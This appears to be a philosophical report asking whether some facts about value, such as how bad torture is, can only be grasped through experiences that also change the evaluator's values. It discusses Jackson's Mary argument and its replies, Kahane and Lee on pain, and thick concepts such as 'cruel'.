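# Whether some facts about value can only be conveyed by experience that changes the evaluator

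## The claim and the background it needs

Some philosophers hold that people can fully grasp how good or bad certain experiences are only by having them. Many also think that such experiences, including severe pain, war and parenthood, change what a person cares about. Together these ideas raise a problem for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about and how anyone could know them to be true. A person who hasn't had the experience doesn't fully know what she is judging, but having it may change the standards she judges by. In this report, the *evaluator* is the person or system doing the judging, and a *value fact* is a fact about how good or bad something is, whether or not that fact depends on anyone's attitudes.

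A hypothetical judge has never felt pain, like some real people with a rare inherited condition. She must decide whether a certain world is acceptable. Most of its inhabitants live well, but a few thousand are tortured. She has the medical files, the recordings and everything the victims ever said. She readily agrees that torture is bad, but she has difficulty deciding whether it is so bad that the good lives of the others cannot make up for it. If a doctor gave her the capacity to feel pain for a week, she might learn what she had been missing. She might also start to rank relief from pain above liberty, knowledge and everything else she used to value. It would then be hard to say whether she had learned that the world was unacceptable or had become someone with different values.

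If her predicament is a general one, a world could be terrible in a way that nobody can show its evaluators without turning them into different evaluators. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Description leaves out some value facts.
2. The experience that supplies those facts changes the evaluator's values.
3. No substitute for the experience, such as a report or a summary, carries enough of them.
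4. Some very bad worlds are bad because of such facts.

Premise (2) has to be about *terminal* values, the things a person values for their own sake, not *instrumental* values, which she holds because of what they lead to. A judge who learns that aspirin works will start to value aspirin, but any useful information changes people in that way, and nobody would call her a different judge. The argument requires a change in what she values for its own sake, such as starting to value freedom from pain or ceasing to value courage. The two kinds of change can look the same from outside. A woman who spends her week in pain and then campaigns for better anaesthetics may have acquired a new terminal value, or she may have learned what her concern for other people already required.

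Each premise can be true while the next is false. Someone who has read every review of durian, a fruit notorious for its smell, may learn how good it is only by tasting it, and tasting it may leave her terminal values unchanged. Premise (1) would then be true of durian and premise (2) false.

War is a more likely example of an experience that changes people. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, discusses Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote a book to explain what going to war was like, partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them. Suppose the war changed what Marlantes values for its own sake. If his readers still get an adequate sense of how bad it was without their own values changing, premise (2) is true of war but premise (3) is false. Even if no book could give readers that sense, premise (4) would not follow. Every very bad world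 might be very bad for reasons anyone can state, such as that its inhabitants starve, die young and beg for release, and what no book can convey might only make it somewhat worse than outsiders think.

Much of the argument depends on premise (2). Without it, the judge could go through her week of pain, return with her values unchanged, and give a better verdict. Because the experience changes her values, she cannot get the information she lacks and remain the same judge.

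### That it is bad, why it is bad, how bad it is

People can grasp a value fact to different degrees, and the argument is much more plausible for some degrees than for others. The judge can take it on someone's word *that* torture is bad, understand *why* it is bad, or grasp *how bad* it is.

She can know that torture is bad, because billions of people agree that it is and she has no reason to distrust them. If she only had to sort worlds into those that contain something bad and those that do not, she would do it about as well as anyone.

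It is harder to say whether the judge understands why torture is bad. She can give many reasons: victims will do almost anything to escape, they cannot think or plan while it lasts, and many of them live in fear for years afterwards. But a victim asked why torture is bad might well answer only that it hurts. The judge can repeat that answer, but whether she understands it depends on whether pain is bad because of its effects, which she can study, or because of how it feels.

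To decide whether the world is acceptable, she has to know how bad the torture is. Victims can tell her what they would give up to avoid another month of it, such as a hand or five years of life. With enough of these comparisons, she could place torture on a scale next to losses she does understand. Cath points out that to know when, where or why something happened is to know an answer to a question. Some answers are fuller than others, so such knowledge comes in degrees, and a person can know in part why the Roman Empire fell. "How bad torture is" has the same grammatical form, so the judge who has collected the victims' trade-offs knows in part how bad it is. But she cannot check the figures for herself, and she could not place a new form of suffering on the scale until someone had compared it with something else. Premise (1) is most plausible if the question of how bad torture is has some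 further answer that only people who have felt pain know.

### Mary, and four replies

The standard test case for whether description leaves anything out is a thought experiment about colour, published in 1982 by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths strike the retina and how the brain then brings someone to say "the sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson later wrote that "she will not say 'ho, hum'" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes*, 2009).

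In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, 82% of respondents shared the intuition that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. The psychologist Knut Nordby, who specialised in colour vision but saw no colours himself, was close to a real-life Mary.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He reasoned that Mary has complete physical knowledge of colour vision, so she knows all the physical facts about it. Yet she lacks some knowledge about colour vision, so he concluded that there is some fact about it she does not know, and that this fact cannot be physical. Most of the dispute since then has been over whether lacking a piece of knowledge means lacking a fact.

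The judge has a problem if even the most complete description anyone could give her lacks a fact she needs for her verdict. It makes little difference whether that fact is physical. But it must bear on value, which Mary's case doesn't require. *What-it-is-like knowledge*, knowledge of how an experience feels to the person having it, need not concern value, and red as such is neither good nor bad. Mary's case can show at most that a science of pain would leave out how pain feels. Showing that the feeling also teaches something about value takes a further step, and the philosopher Guy Kahane has offered an argument for it based on a person's first experience of pain.

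Philosophers have answered Jackson in four main ways, and the answers differ on whether anything remains that could stay hidden from an evaluator.

**She gains only an ability.** In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that knowing what it is like to taste Vegemite, a yeast spread, consists of the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imagining it, such as whether one would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He held that this knowledge is not information, because it rules out no possibility that was open before. He compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores the information it receives and reasons with it. The other makes a template of each pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Such a machine need not be able to build a template from a stored description,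 and when it finally meets the pattern it gains an ability but no information. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) listed the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience. Laurence Nemirow, who had worked out the reply in a 1979 dissertation, named only knowing how to imagine it.

Earl Conee objected by describing a Mary who has no visual imagination. While she stares at a ripe tomato, she surely knows what red is like, but she cannot picture it. Nemirow replied that a Mary who lacks imagination may lack this knowledge too. This reply does little more than restate his view, and it does not convince Cath either.

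If Lewis is right, there is no hidden fact, and premise (1) is false as it stands. But the judge is still worse off than someone who has felt pain. Lewis allowed that his machine, before it has the template, "lacks information in usable form". A judge who knows every fact about torture but cannot use some of them could easily misjudge the world she is evaluating. So a weaker version of the premise survives, which concerns a skill that no description can impart.

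**She learns an old fact under a new concept.** Most physicalists who reply to Jackson give this answer. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus and there is only one fact to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. John knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. When someone corrects him, he gains knowledge but learns no new fact about where people are. Similarly, Mary had already thought about the experience of red using the concepts of neuroscience, and seeing red gives her a *phenomenal concept* of it, which lets her think about how it feels. She could not have worked out from the scientific concept that both concepts apply to the same thing.

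If facts are just ways the world is, no fact is missing here either. But John's example shows that this is little help in practice, since a man in his condition will miss his train. The judge may have the fact that makes torture terrible in her files, as a record of nerve activity, and fail to recognise it. Whether this counts as a hidden value fact depends partly on how finely one distinguishes facts, and premise (1) is more secure if one distinguishes them finely.

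Derek Ball and Michael Tye deny that the concept is out of Mary's reach before she sees red. People often borrow concepts from those around them, and she could think about red experiences using the word as her colleagues do. The judge talks about pain in this way. Torin Alter replies that someone can borrow a concept without mastering it, and that mastery may require the experience. His distinction fits the judge well, since she can say truly that torture causes agony and still be poor at judging what follows from that.

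**Mary becomes acquainted with something but learns no new fact.** Cath attributes this reply to Conee. Besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things, Conee recognises a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing. To be acquainted with an experience, one only has to have it and notice it. Mary could have known every fact about the quality of red experiences without being acquainted with the quality itself.

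On this account there are again no hidden facts, only an unfamiliar quality. Cath doubts that becoming acquainted with the quality can be separated so neatly from learning a fact. Mary might well say that she had always wondered what it is like to see red, and that now she knows. She was wondering about a question, and settling a question takes an answer, so she seems to have learned that *this* is what seeing red is like. Howell (2007) goes further, arguing that the other replies he considers, including those from abilities and phenomenal concepts, ultimately reduce to the acquaintance reply. He also argues that accepting this reply means conceding the main premise of an argument against *objectivism*, the view that an objective description of what exists can be complete. A physicalist could accept all this and stay a physicalist, but she would have to admit that one can understand some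 aspects of reality only by having certain experiences. That admission gives premise (1) nearly all the support it needs, leaving only the link to value to be shown.

**She learns nothing.** Daniel Dennett thinks that people who share Jackson's intuition have failed to imagine what knowing *everything* physical would be like. He argues that if Mary's captors tried to trick her with a blue banana as her first coloured object, she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour. Jackson himself later gave up his argument. He wrote in *Mind and Illusion* that he had "capitulated", and *Postscript on Qualia* concludes that one can in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical world. On his later view, to see red is to be in a state that represents something as red, and people mistake the redness for a property of the experience that Mary had yet to discover.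 On her release, she enters a new kind of state. Knowing what it is like to be in that state is presumably being able to recognise, remember and imagine it, which brings Jackson close to Lewis.

If Dennett is right, an evaluator who knew all the physical facts would miss nothing, but no such evaluator exists. According to the notes for MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines*, Dennett grants that Mary would learn something in any realistic version of the story that readers can easily imagine, and the judge with her medical files is a realistic case. A fact that follows from the physical facts only by a deduction no one can carry out is as unavailable to her as one that does not follow at all, although better science might make the deduction easier.

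Premise (1) is doubtful as a claim about facts, since none of the four replies to Jackson involves an extra fact. It is much more plausible as a claim about what an actual evaluator can take in from a description, since none of the replies implies that the judge is as well equipped as someone who has felt pain.

How far below that level she stands is a separate question. Lee argues in *Knowing What It's Like* that what-it-is-like knowledge runs along a spectrum from approximate to exact, whereas the Mary literature mostly treats it as something a person either has or lacks. Lee's Professor Gray studies colour but sees only in black and white. He can still work out that seeing scarlet is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet, and he has a better idea of what seeing scarlet is like than Professor Black, an equally learned colleague who has no eyes. The judge has presumably felt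 nausea, itching, fear and grief, which would put her closer to Gray than to Black.

By the same reasoning, having an experience once may not be enough. Lee describes a Ms. Scarlet who gets five minutes a day with a hundred shades of red and still confuses scarlet with vermilion on the second day. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates two steps that Mary takes at once. Her Marianna sees coloured walls and paintings before she sees the sky, so she knows what blue is like but can still wonder whether the sky looks blue to other people. Similarly, after her week of pain, the judge might know what her own pain was like but still have to find out how far the pain of torture resembles it.

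### Where the value comes from

Premise (4), that some very bad worlds are bad because of facts like these, means different things depending on what makes anything bad. On some views value is *evaluator-independent*, and torture, for example, is bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. On others it is *evaluator-derived*, and things are good or bad because of the attitudes some evaluator takes, or would take, towards them.

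If value is independent of evaluators, premise (4) is easy to understand. A world could be terrible while everyone who judges it is mistaken, just as a bridge can be unsafe while every engineer approves of it. Premise (2) then becomes a problem about evidence. The judge's week of pain might bring her values closer to the truth, or it might make her obsess over pain and overlook everything else. She would have no neutral position from which to tell which had happened.

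If value derives from attitudes, it matters whose attitudes they are. Suppose torture is bad because of how much its victims hate it. The victims know that they hate it and can say so, so the badness would be hidden from others only to the extent that victims cannot report how strong their aversion is. Jackson remarks in passing that how much we dislike a pain is arguably part of its feel. If so, a judge who does not know the feel does not fully know the dislike either. But people show how much they dislike a pain by what they will do and give up to stop it, and the look of red has no such outward measure. Pain may therefore be easier to describe than colour in the respect that matters most for value, which is how much people dislike it.

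Suppose instead that the judge's own attitudes determine what counts as bad for the purposes of her verdict. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's term *hellworld* fits this view, since it means a world of very low value by our own values. Something can still be hidden from the judge. She may care, for its own sake, that nobody should suffer what they would give anything to escape, and not realise how much of that suffering the world contains. The world is then already bad by her values, and she lacks only the information to see that it is.

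Premise (2) is a problem for this version of the argument. If the week of pain gives her new terminal values, her later verdict follows from those and does not show that the world was terrible by her old ones. The more the experience changes her, the less reason there is to say that it revealed something she had missed before. Someone who thinks value comes from the judge's own attitudes therefore has to find a fact about value that already held under her old values, but that she could learn only through an experience that replaced them.

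## Whether feeling pain teaches that pain is bad

Seeing red for the first time may teach Mary nothing about value. Pain is a better test, because it is hard to regard the feeling of a badly burned hand as neither good nor bad. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) argues that an agent who first experiences pain gains new *normative knowledge*, which is knowledge about what is good or bad, or about what there is reason to do. He uses this against *internalism*, the view that a person's reasons depend on the motivation she already has. If internalism is true, the judge has a reason to learn Italian only if doing so would serve something she wants or cares about.

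Applied to the judge, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before her week of pain, she knows everything that description can tell her about pain, including what people in pain do and want. She also knows her own motivations.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns that it is bad and that there is reason to avoid it.
3. If internalism is true, facts about her reasons are facts about her motivations and what would serve them, and she already knew those.
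4. Internalists therefore cannot explain what she has learned.

An internalist could reply that the pain makes her want it to stop, and that this new desire gives her a new reason. But she knew from her files that people in pain want it to stop, so she could have predicted that she would want the same and would then have a reason to take a painkiller. If she still learns something when the pain starts, it must be something else. She may also come to think that the pain of the patients in her files was bad all along, and that she had a reason to help them that she had not appreciated. An internalist can agree with her only if helping them would have served something she already cared about.

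Kahane thinks the same difficulty arises for *subjectivists*, who derive all value from people's attitudes, and for *constructivists*, who hold that truths about value are whatever follows from a certain standpoint or procedure, such as reasoning consistently from what one already values. The judge could learn about people's attitudes from a survey and carry out the constructivist's procedure by reasoning, and neither seems to require having felt pain. A constructivist could insist that whoever carries out the procedure must first know how pain feels, but would then have to explain why the feeling makes such a difference to the result.

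Kahane's argument requires only normative knowledge that the judge's motivations do not account for, so a physicalist can accept it, unlike Jackson's argument, which requires Mary to learn a nonphysical fact. According to Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Kahane also suggests that someone could turn his argument against physicalism, though he does not do so himself. Mørch sets out that version: people can know all physical facts without having any particular experience, but they cannot know some normative facts that way, so some facts are not physical. A physicalist could avoid this conclusion by denying that there are any normative facts. David Chalmers thinks this is possible because moral facts, unlike feelings, do not force themselves on us. Kahane finds the remark odd because the badness of pain does seem to force itself on people, and through a feeling.

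The second step needs some care because the judge already knew that pain is bad, since everyone had told her so. On Mørch's reading, Kahane's agent learns *why* pain is bad and why people should not inflict it on others. That is easier to defend than the claim that she learns *that* it is bad. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, adds a reason to think her earlier knowledge was limited. If she understood pain only as a state that injuries cause and that people try to get out of, she arguably could not see for herself that it was bad.

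Lee's own thesis is that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. This contradicts a widely held principle that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Lee recommends that doubtful readers heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it, and ask whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad one. But the thesis is only that feeling pain is *enough* to know that it is bad. Premise (1) of the larger argument requires that feeling pain is also necessary, and someone could agree with Lee about the skillet while thinking that a good enough description could also teach that pain is bad. The point about thin concepts partly supports the claim that the feeling is necessary.

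Lee also asks readers to consider a *hedonic invert*, whose pains hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from how they feel that they are good. Philosophers have defended the possibility of perfectly rational people who think it permissible to kill for fun, but Lee knows of no one who has defended a perfectly rational hedonic invert. Lee's explanation is that the invert has the knowledge that shows pain to be bad and draws the opposite conclusion from it. Inverts may instead seem absurd because nobody can hate a feeling as much as people hate pain and sincerely call it good. In that case, the absurdity comes from the hatred, and the feeling itself may be neutral.

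### Does she only learn that she dislikes it?

This rival explanation suggests a reply to Kahane. The judge learns that she intensely dislikes a certain sensation, and she mistakes this fact about her psychology for a discovery about value.

Two observations support the reply. Unpleasant experiences seem to have no single sensation in common, so something else must make them all bad. And some patients who have had a frontal lobotomy seem to feel the sensation of pain without disliking it. Most philosophers agree that what these patients feel is not bad, which suggests that the dislike alone makes pain bad.

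In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane accepts that pain is bad only when the person dislikes it, but he denies that this makes its badness a matter of attitudes. On one view, the sensation is bad because the person wants it to stop. On another, the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it, which Kahane calls suffering, is bad. The two views differ about someone who is in agony and also wants it to continue. On the first, that desire competes on equal terms with her wish for it to stop, while on the second, she is being irrational. On the second view, she also has a reason to avoid tomorrow's agony even if she doesn't care about it today, whereas on the first she has one only if she cares.

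Kahane then argues that people feel the dislike as part of the experience. Desires and emotions are often conscious, and when they are, they are part of what a person's experience is like. If the dislike were not part of the experience, someone could have exactly the same total experience as a person in excruciating pain and be enjoying it, which he thinks no one can make sense of. He adds that people can be wrong about what they want but can hardly be wrong about whether they are suffering, so suffering cannot consist merely in wanting something to stop. If he is right, the judge learns not only that she has a certain attitude but also what having it is like, which she could not have learned from a survey.

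Lee reaches a similar conclusion by asking how pain's hurting is related to people's dislike of it. If people dislike pain because it hurts, then the hurting ultimately explains why it is bad. If pain hurts because people dislike it, one can still say that it is bad because it hurts. The dislike could explain the badness in place of the feeling only if the two were independent. Someone could then have the most painful experience of her life, with every feeling unchanged, and not dislike it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine and, even if it could happen, very hard to believe that it would be harmless.

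These arguments make it plausible that hurting and disliking occur together, but they do less to show which of them makes pain bad. A subjectivist could agree that nobody could feel exactly like that and enjoy it, because such strong dislike always shows up in experience, and still maintain that the dislike makes the state bad. Kahane calls the step from "suffering never changes unless the experience changes" to "suffering is bad because of how it feels" very small, but the subjectivist disputes it. If the subjectivist is right, the judge could have learned most of what she needed from the victims' trade-offs.

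### Pain that does not hurt

Patients with *pain asymbolia*, a neurological disorder, report pain that does not hurt or that they have no inclination to avoid. *Pain for Ethicists*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, notes numerous published cases of people who, for various reasons, report pain without finding it unpleasant. Kahane regards asymbolia as better evidence than lobotomy. He writes that philosophers tend to misreport the effects of lobotomy, and that it is not clear that lobotomy patients are completely indifferent to their pain. If someone can have the sensation and not mind it at all, the sensation alone cannot teach anyone that pain is bad.

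In the reverse case, a patient with a different kind of brain lesion reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it but could not describe it further. The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that ordinary pain, which seems simple, combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness. Mørch stresses that people feel both parts, and that there is no evidence of anyone feeling the unpleasantness without trying to avoid it. An asymbolic patient who burned her hand for the first time would learn what the sensation is like but nothing about its badness. Kahane's argument can still hold if it is about unpleasantness, which the asymbolic patient does not feel.

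But then the judge may have less to learn, since she has already felt nausea, fear and grief. Kahane compares unpleasantness to being coloured rather than to being red, because unpleasant experiences can differ as much as shades of colour do and still be of one type. If so, she already knows what it is for an experience to be unpleasant. Only an agent who had never had an unpleasant experience could discover from a burn that experiences can be bad, and probably no human evaluator is like that. The judge could still discover a new kind of unpleasantness, perhaps one far more intense than any she has known.

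### From how it feels to whether it is bad

Someone could grant that the judge learns exactly how pain feels and still deny that she learns anything about its value. Joe Carlsmith makes this case in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, against people who argue that only pleasure and pain matter. They believe that everyone is directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, just as everyone is with how red looks, and that nobody has such access to any other value. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that people are directly acquainted with their experiences and that pleasure has a distinctive feel, but he thinks the argument still fails.

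Suppose first that goodness is something over and above the natural world. Pleasure is part of the natural world, so a person who feels it learns about a natural thing, not about this extra property. If goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, pleasure would feel exactly as it does now, and people would be just as convinced that it was good. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, who believes that nothing is good or bad. She can agree that pleasure feels good, and even that she could not be wrong about how it feels, because these claims only describe her experience. She has not agreed that pleasure is good in the sense that there is reason to promote it.

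If goodness is itself a natural property, people need an account of what "good" means to find out which property it is. Attending closely to pleasure does not provide that account. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette offers one, in which the concept of goodness is the same as the concept of the way pleasure feels. If she is right, being acquainted with pleasure is being acquainted with goodness, but as Carlsmith points out, this conclusion depends mainly on her definition.

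Carlsmith also describes a witness who sees his neighbour, a physicist, kidnapped and locked in a machine that gives her a somewhat more pleasant life of illusions, although she had formally refused any such treatment. The witness is convinced that this is wrong because it overrides her will, and he may be as confident of that as he is that a hot bath is good. People's unusual certainty that pain is bad is therefore weak evidence that they know it in some special way.

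Neither Kahane nor Lee has to claim that only pleasure and pain matter, so some of Carlsmith's criticism doesn't apply to them. Lee makes no claim about how reliable introspection is, and counts facts about the value of experiences as natural facts, so knowing them doesn't require access to a separate realm. A nihilist can still know how a burn feels and say it isn't bad. Lee replies that people sometimes deny what they are in a position to know, usually because a philosophical argument has misled them. Lee has no explanation of *why* the badness follows from the feeling, but argues that people reasonably believe that large-scale facts follow from facts about particles without agreeing on why. The comparison is limited, because scientists can explain in some detail how the behaviour of molecules makes water a liquid, but nobody can explain in a similar way why the feel of a burn makes it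 bad.

Feeling more pain would not settle this dispute, since Lee and the nihilist already agree about how pain feels. If the nihilist's distinction is sound, the judge learns a descriptive fact from her week of pain, and any verdict she reaches comes from standards she already had. She might still need the experience to apply one of those standards, but she would not learn from it whether the standard was correct.

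Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the philosophy of motivation, normativity, and self-knowledge*, thinks people can introspect normative facts directly. On this view, someone with a migraine takes a painkiller because she is aware that her state is bad, and she does not seem to infer this or to need a further emotion or intuition to recognize it. But Carlsmith's nihilist also takes painkillers, simply because she wants the headache to stop, so the behaviour fits either account. Kinakin extends the proposal from badness to wrongness with the example of Susan, who habitually lies to her mother about having cleaned her room. After an ethics class, she forms the same intention to lie, but this time its wrongness strikes her and she tells the truth.

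The example seems to count against him. Susan had formed the same intention many times without noticing anything wrong with it, which suggests that the class gave her a standard she was now applying. If the class had taught her that disagreeing with one's mother is wicked, a harmless intention might have struck her as wrong too. Pain is a better case for introspection because people mind a burn without being taught to. Even there, the judge may introspect only that the pain is bad *for her*. Kinakin doubts that introspection is limited to this, but the judge has to decide how much the victims' pain should count against other people's good lives, and she can't learn that from being aware that her own pain is bad for her.

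### Pain as an explanation of what people do

Mørch claims that feeling pain shows us why people try to avoid it, which even the nihilist could accept. She imagines a Mary who knows the whole science of pain but has never felt it. When Mary burns her hand, she thinks that she now understands why people try to avoid this, and she has no further question about why something that feels *like this* should make people avoid it. In science, by contrast, one can explain a law of chemistry by a law of physics and then find that there is no answer to why the law of physics holds. Mørch adds a second woman, Maya, who has had little education and does not know that people avoid pain. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict, without watching how anyone behaves, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have a reason not to.

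A follower of Lewis could say that Maya has gained only an ability to predict, perhaps one that evolution built in because it kept her ancestors alive. Mørch replies that this would not explain why avoiding pain also makes sense to her. Infants seem to expect that objects cannot affect each other at a distance, and this expectation may also be built in, but on reflection people find no reason why action at a distance should be impossible.

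If Mørch is right, the judge would understand from the inside, after her week, why torture victims confess to things they didn't do. That wouldn't show that they are right to care so much about their pain, just as a smoker's understanding from the inside why smokers want cigarettes doesn't show that cigarettes are good.

Many philosophers have wanted to show that someone who sees others' suffering and does not care is making a mistake, but they have had trouble saying what the mistake is. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, argues that such a person is ignorant because she is not acquainted with the suffering. He takes suffering to consist of a pain and a felt aversion to it, and he argues that anyone directly acquainted with another person's suffering would necessarily be moved to relieve it. He accepts that nobody can have this direct acquaintance. Empathy is the nearest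 substitute, since distress at someone's suffering is itself unpleasant and so approximates that suffering. People who feel this distress can help the sufferer or look away, and Atiq thinks that those who help show a kind of intellectual courage, much like people who resist wishful thinking.

One difficulty for Atiq's account is that kind people are not acquainted with other people's suffering either. They differ from callous people only in how closely they approximate it, and a skilled torturer may have a very good idea of what his victim is feeling. Even if this difficulty is not solved, the account matters to the larger argument. If part of what one has to know about suffering is a felt aversion, and feeling an aversion involves being moved by it, then nobody could acquire the knowledge without acquiring a motive. The judge could not learn what she was missing and remain as detached as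 before. Premises (1) and (2) would then be connected, although a motive that lasts a week falls far short of a new terminal value.

### How bad extreme suffering is

According to Lee, someone who knows what an experience is like can usually tell at least roughly how good or bad it is. The examples include drinking coffee, swimming in a pool and petting a friendly wombat. Rough knowledge is enough to decide whether to pet the wombat, but it may not be enough for the judge's verdict on a world that contains torture.

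Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding think that comfortable people are especially bad at judgements like hers. Both defend *suffering-focused ethics*, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and they are concerned mainly with the most extreme suffering. They argue that only people who have experienced such suffering really understand how bad it is. If they are right, someone who thinks that enough happiness could make up for torture may not know how bad torture is.

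The claim is plausible for some degrees of knowledge and not for others. In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Cath raises this problem for the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people cannot assess the value of certain experiences in advance because they do not know what those experiences are like. Knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and Cath suspects that some arguments of this form equivocate, because the knowledge that outsiders cannot have may be more than they need to assess the experience's value. Perhaps only survivors of torture fully know what it is like, but someone who has broken a leg may know enough to see that torture is appalling and that preventing it matters more than almost anything. Tomasik and Vinding's claim matters only if the knowledge she still lacks would change her verdict. It might do so if, for instance, suffering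 beyond a certain intensity is so bad that nothing could make up for it, and a broken leg gives no hint of that intensity. That could be true, but by Tomasik and Vinding's own account, only people who have suffered beyond that level could confirm it.

The same argument can be made for bliss. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, thinks it foolish to scorn pleasure at its best, which he says would be "something oceanic, titanic, breathtaking" to anyone who could experience it. Suppose a woman who has experienced it tells the judge that words cannot describe it, that one hour of it would be worth any amount of torture, and that anyone who disagrees has never felt it. A torture survivor tells the judge that no amount of bliss could make up for one hour of what he went through, and that anyone who disagrees has never felt that. They cannot both be right. If having felt one of these extremes gives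 a person authority to compare them, both witnesses have that authority, although neither has felt what the other felt.

Both might also have been in a poor state to judge. People under torture have betrayed friends they would otherwise have died for, and nobody concludes that the friends' lives were worth less than an hour's relief. Pain can move people this strongly without giving them an accurate sense of what else is at stake. Comparing two things requires attention to both, which someone in agony can hardly manage. The effects of heroin suggest that bliss can distort judgement too.

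A defender of Tomasik and Vinding could answer that we should ask survivors who have recovered. If a survivor has thought calmly about his suffering for years and still believes that nothing could make up for it, he is no longer judging it while in agony. His testimony deserves more weight than anything he said at the time, unless his memory of the pain has faded. But calm testimony varies. Many women who call childbirth the worst pain of their lives choose to have another child. Tomasik and Vinding could say that childbirth is not extreme enough to count, but if they decide what counts as extreme by whether people later think it was worth it, their claim becomes true by definition.

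Testimony from people who have known both extremes could break the symmetry. If nearly all of them, when calm, refused an hour of the worst agony in exchange for any number of hours of the greatest bliss, the judge would have good evidence that the agony matters more. Carlsmith grants that people's convictions about pain are already stronger than their convictions about pleasure. But this might only be because the worst human pains are more intense than the best human pleasures. That would not show that suffering matters more than happiness of equal intensity, or that no possible bliss could make up for it.

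It would also help to know whether agony distorts judgement more than bliss does. If it does, for instance by narrowing people's attention more, the judge should trust the blissful woman's testimony more than the victim's, which would count against Tomasik and Vinding. If bliss distorts judgement more, that would count in their favour.

Ethical arguments could also justify giving priority to suffering. One is that the people in agony and the people in bliss may be different people, and giving pleasure to one person does nothing to compensate another for being tortured. Another is that a person who merely lacks bliss is not badly off, whereas a person in agony certainly is. But the judge could understand both arguments without ever having been in pain, so they would not show that the weight of suffering is hidden from people who have not felt it.

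## Value concepts that may be learned only by sharing an outlook

A person can also miss a value fact for reasons unrelated to sensation. An outsider might have felt as much pain as anyone but have grown up in a society with no concept of cruelty, and now live among people who have one. He knows that they disapprove of certain acts, and he can see that many of these acts hurt someone. But he cannot see why they object to these and tolerate others that hurt more. If they tell him that a neighbouring country is terrible because its rulers are cruel, he won't fully understand them.

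"Cruel" expresses a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Thin concepts such as "good", "bad" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". An act can be bad in many ways, but it can be selfish only if the person puts herself ahead of others in some way. Bernard Williams, the philosopher who introduced the term in 1985, thought that many thick concepts belong to particular societies. "Chaste", for instance, works as praise only within a certain sexual morality.

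An outlook here is the set of concerns that leads people to sort acts in a particular way. If an evaluator has to share an outlook to understand what is bad about some worlds, that supports premise (1) without relying on how anything feels.

### Where a rule for "cruel" misfires

Suppose the outsider tries to learn the word from examples. His hosts say that all of these can be cruel:

- kicking a dog
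- teasing a sensitive person
- forgetting to invite someone to a party
- refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it
- leading a gifted young person into debauchery so that she never fulfils her talent

They say that these are not:

- performing a spinal tap
- amputating a leg in the days before anaesthesia
- refusing the chocolate because the child's teeth might rot

The party and spinal tap examples come from Margaret Little, and the chocolate example comes from Simon Kirchin. Pekka Väyrynen quotes both in *Shapelessness in Context*. In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) take the examples of the surgeon and the gifted youth from Hilary Putnam.

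The outsider's first rule is that an act is cruel if it causes great pain. This wrongly includes the surgeon's act and leaves out the corruption of the gifted youth, who may enjoy being corrupted. He then adds that the agent must want the pain or not care about it. The rule now excludes the surgeon's act, but it still leaves out the youth's corruption. So he widens it to cover anyone who causes pain or thwarts a talent, and who wants this result or does not care about it. Then a young pianist wins a conservatory's only scholarship without thinking about her rival, who will now have to give up music. By his rule she is cruel, but his hosts think she did nothing wrong. He could make an exception for fair competition, but to apply it he would have to know what his hosts consider fair, and "fair" is another evaluative word.

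John McDowell argued in 1981 that this kind of failure is no accident. He was attacking *non-cognitivism*, the view that value judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. A non-cognitivist can say that "cruel" combines a factual description with an attitude of disapproval. Applied to this example, McDowell's argument runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" is a description with disapproval added, the description alone settles which acts are cruel.
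2. Someone could then learn the description and apply the word correctly to new acts without any idea of why people disapprove of them.
3. Nobody could do that.
4. So "cruel" is not a description with disapproval added.

Some words do work as step (1) describes. A person who uses the slur "Kraut" adds contempt to the description "German", and anyone who can tell who is German can predict whom he will use it for. McDowell thought words for virtues and vices work differently.

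The usual explanation for step (3) is that cruelty is *shapeless*, meaning that cruel acts have nothing in common, apart from their cruelty, that could be stated in non-evaluative terms. This is compatible with the widely accepted principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. The non-evaluative facts could therefore settle which acts are cruel without containing any pattern that would let the outsider identify them. He could know every such fact about the neighbouring country's prisons and still be unable to tell which of their practices were cruel.

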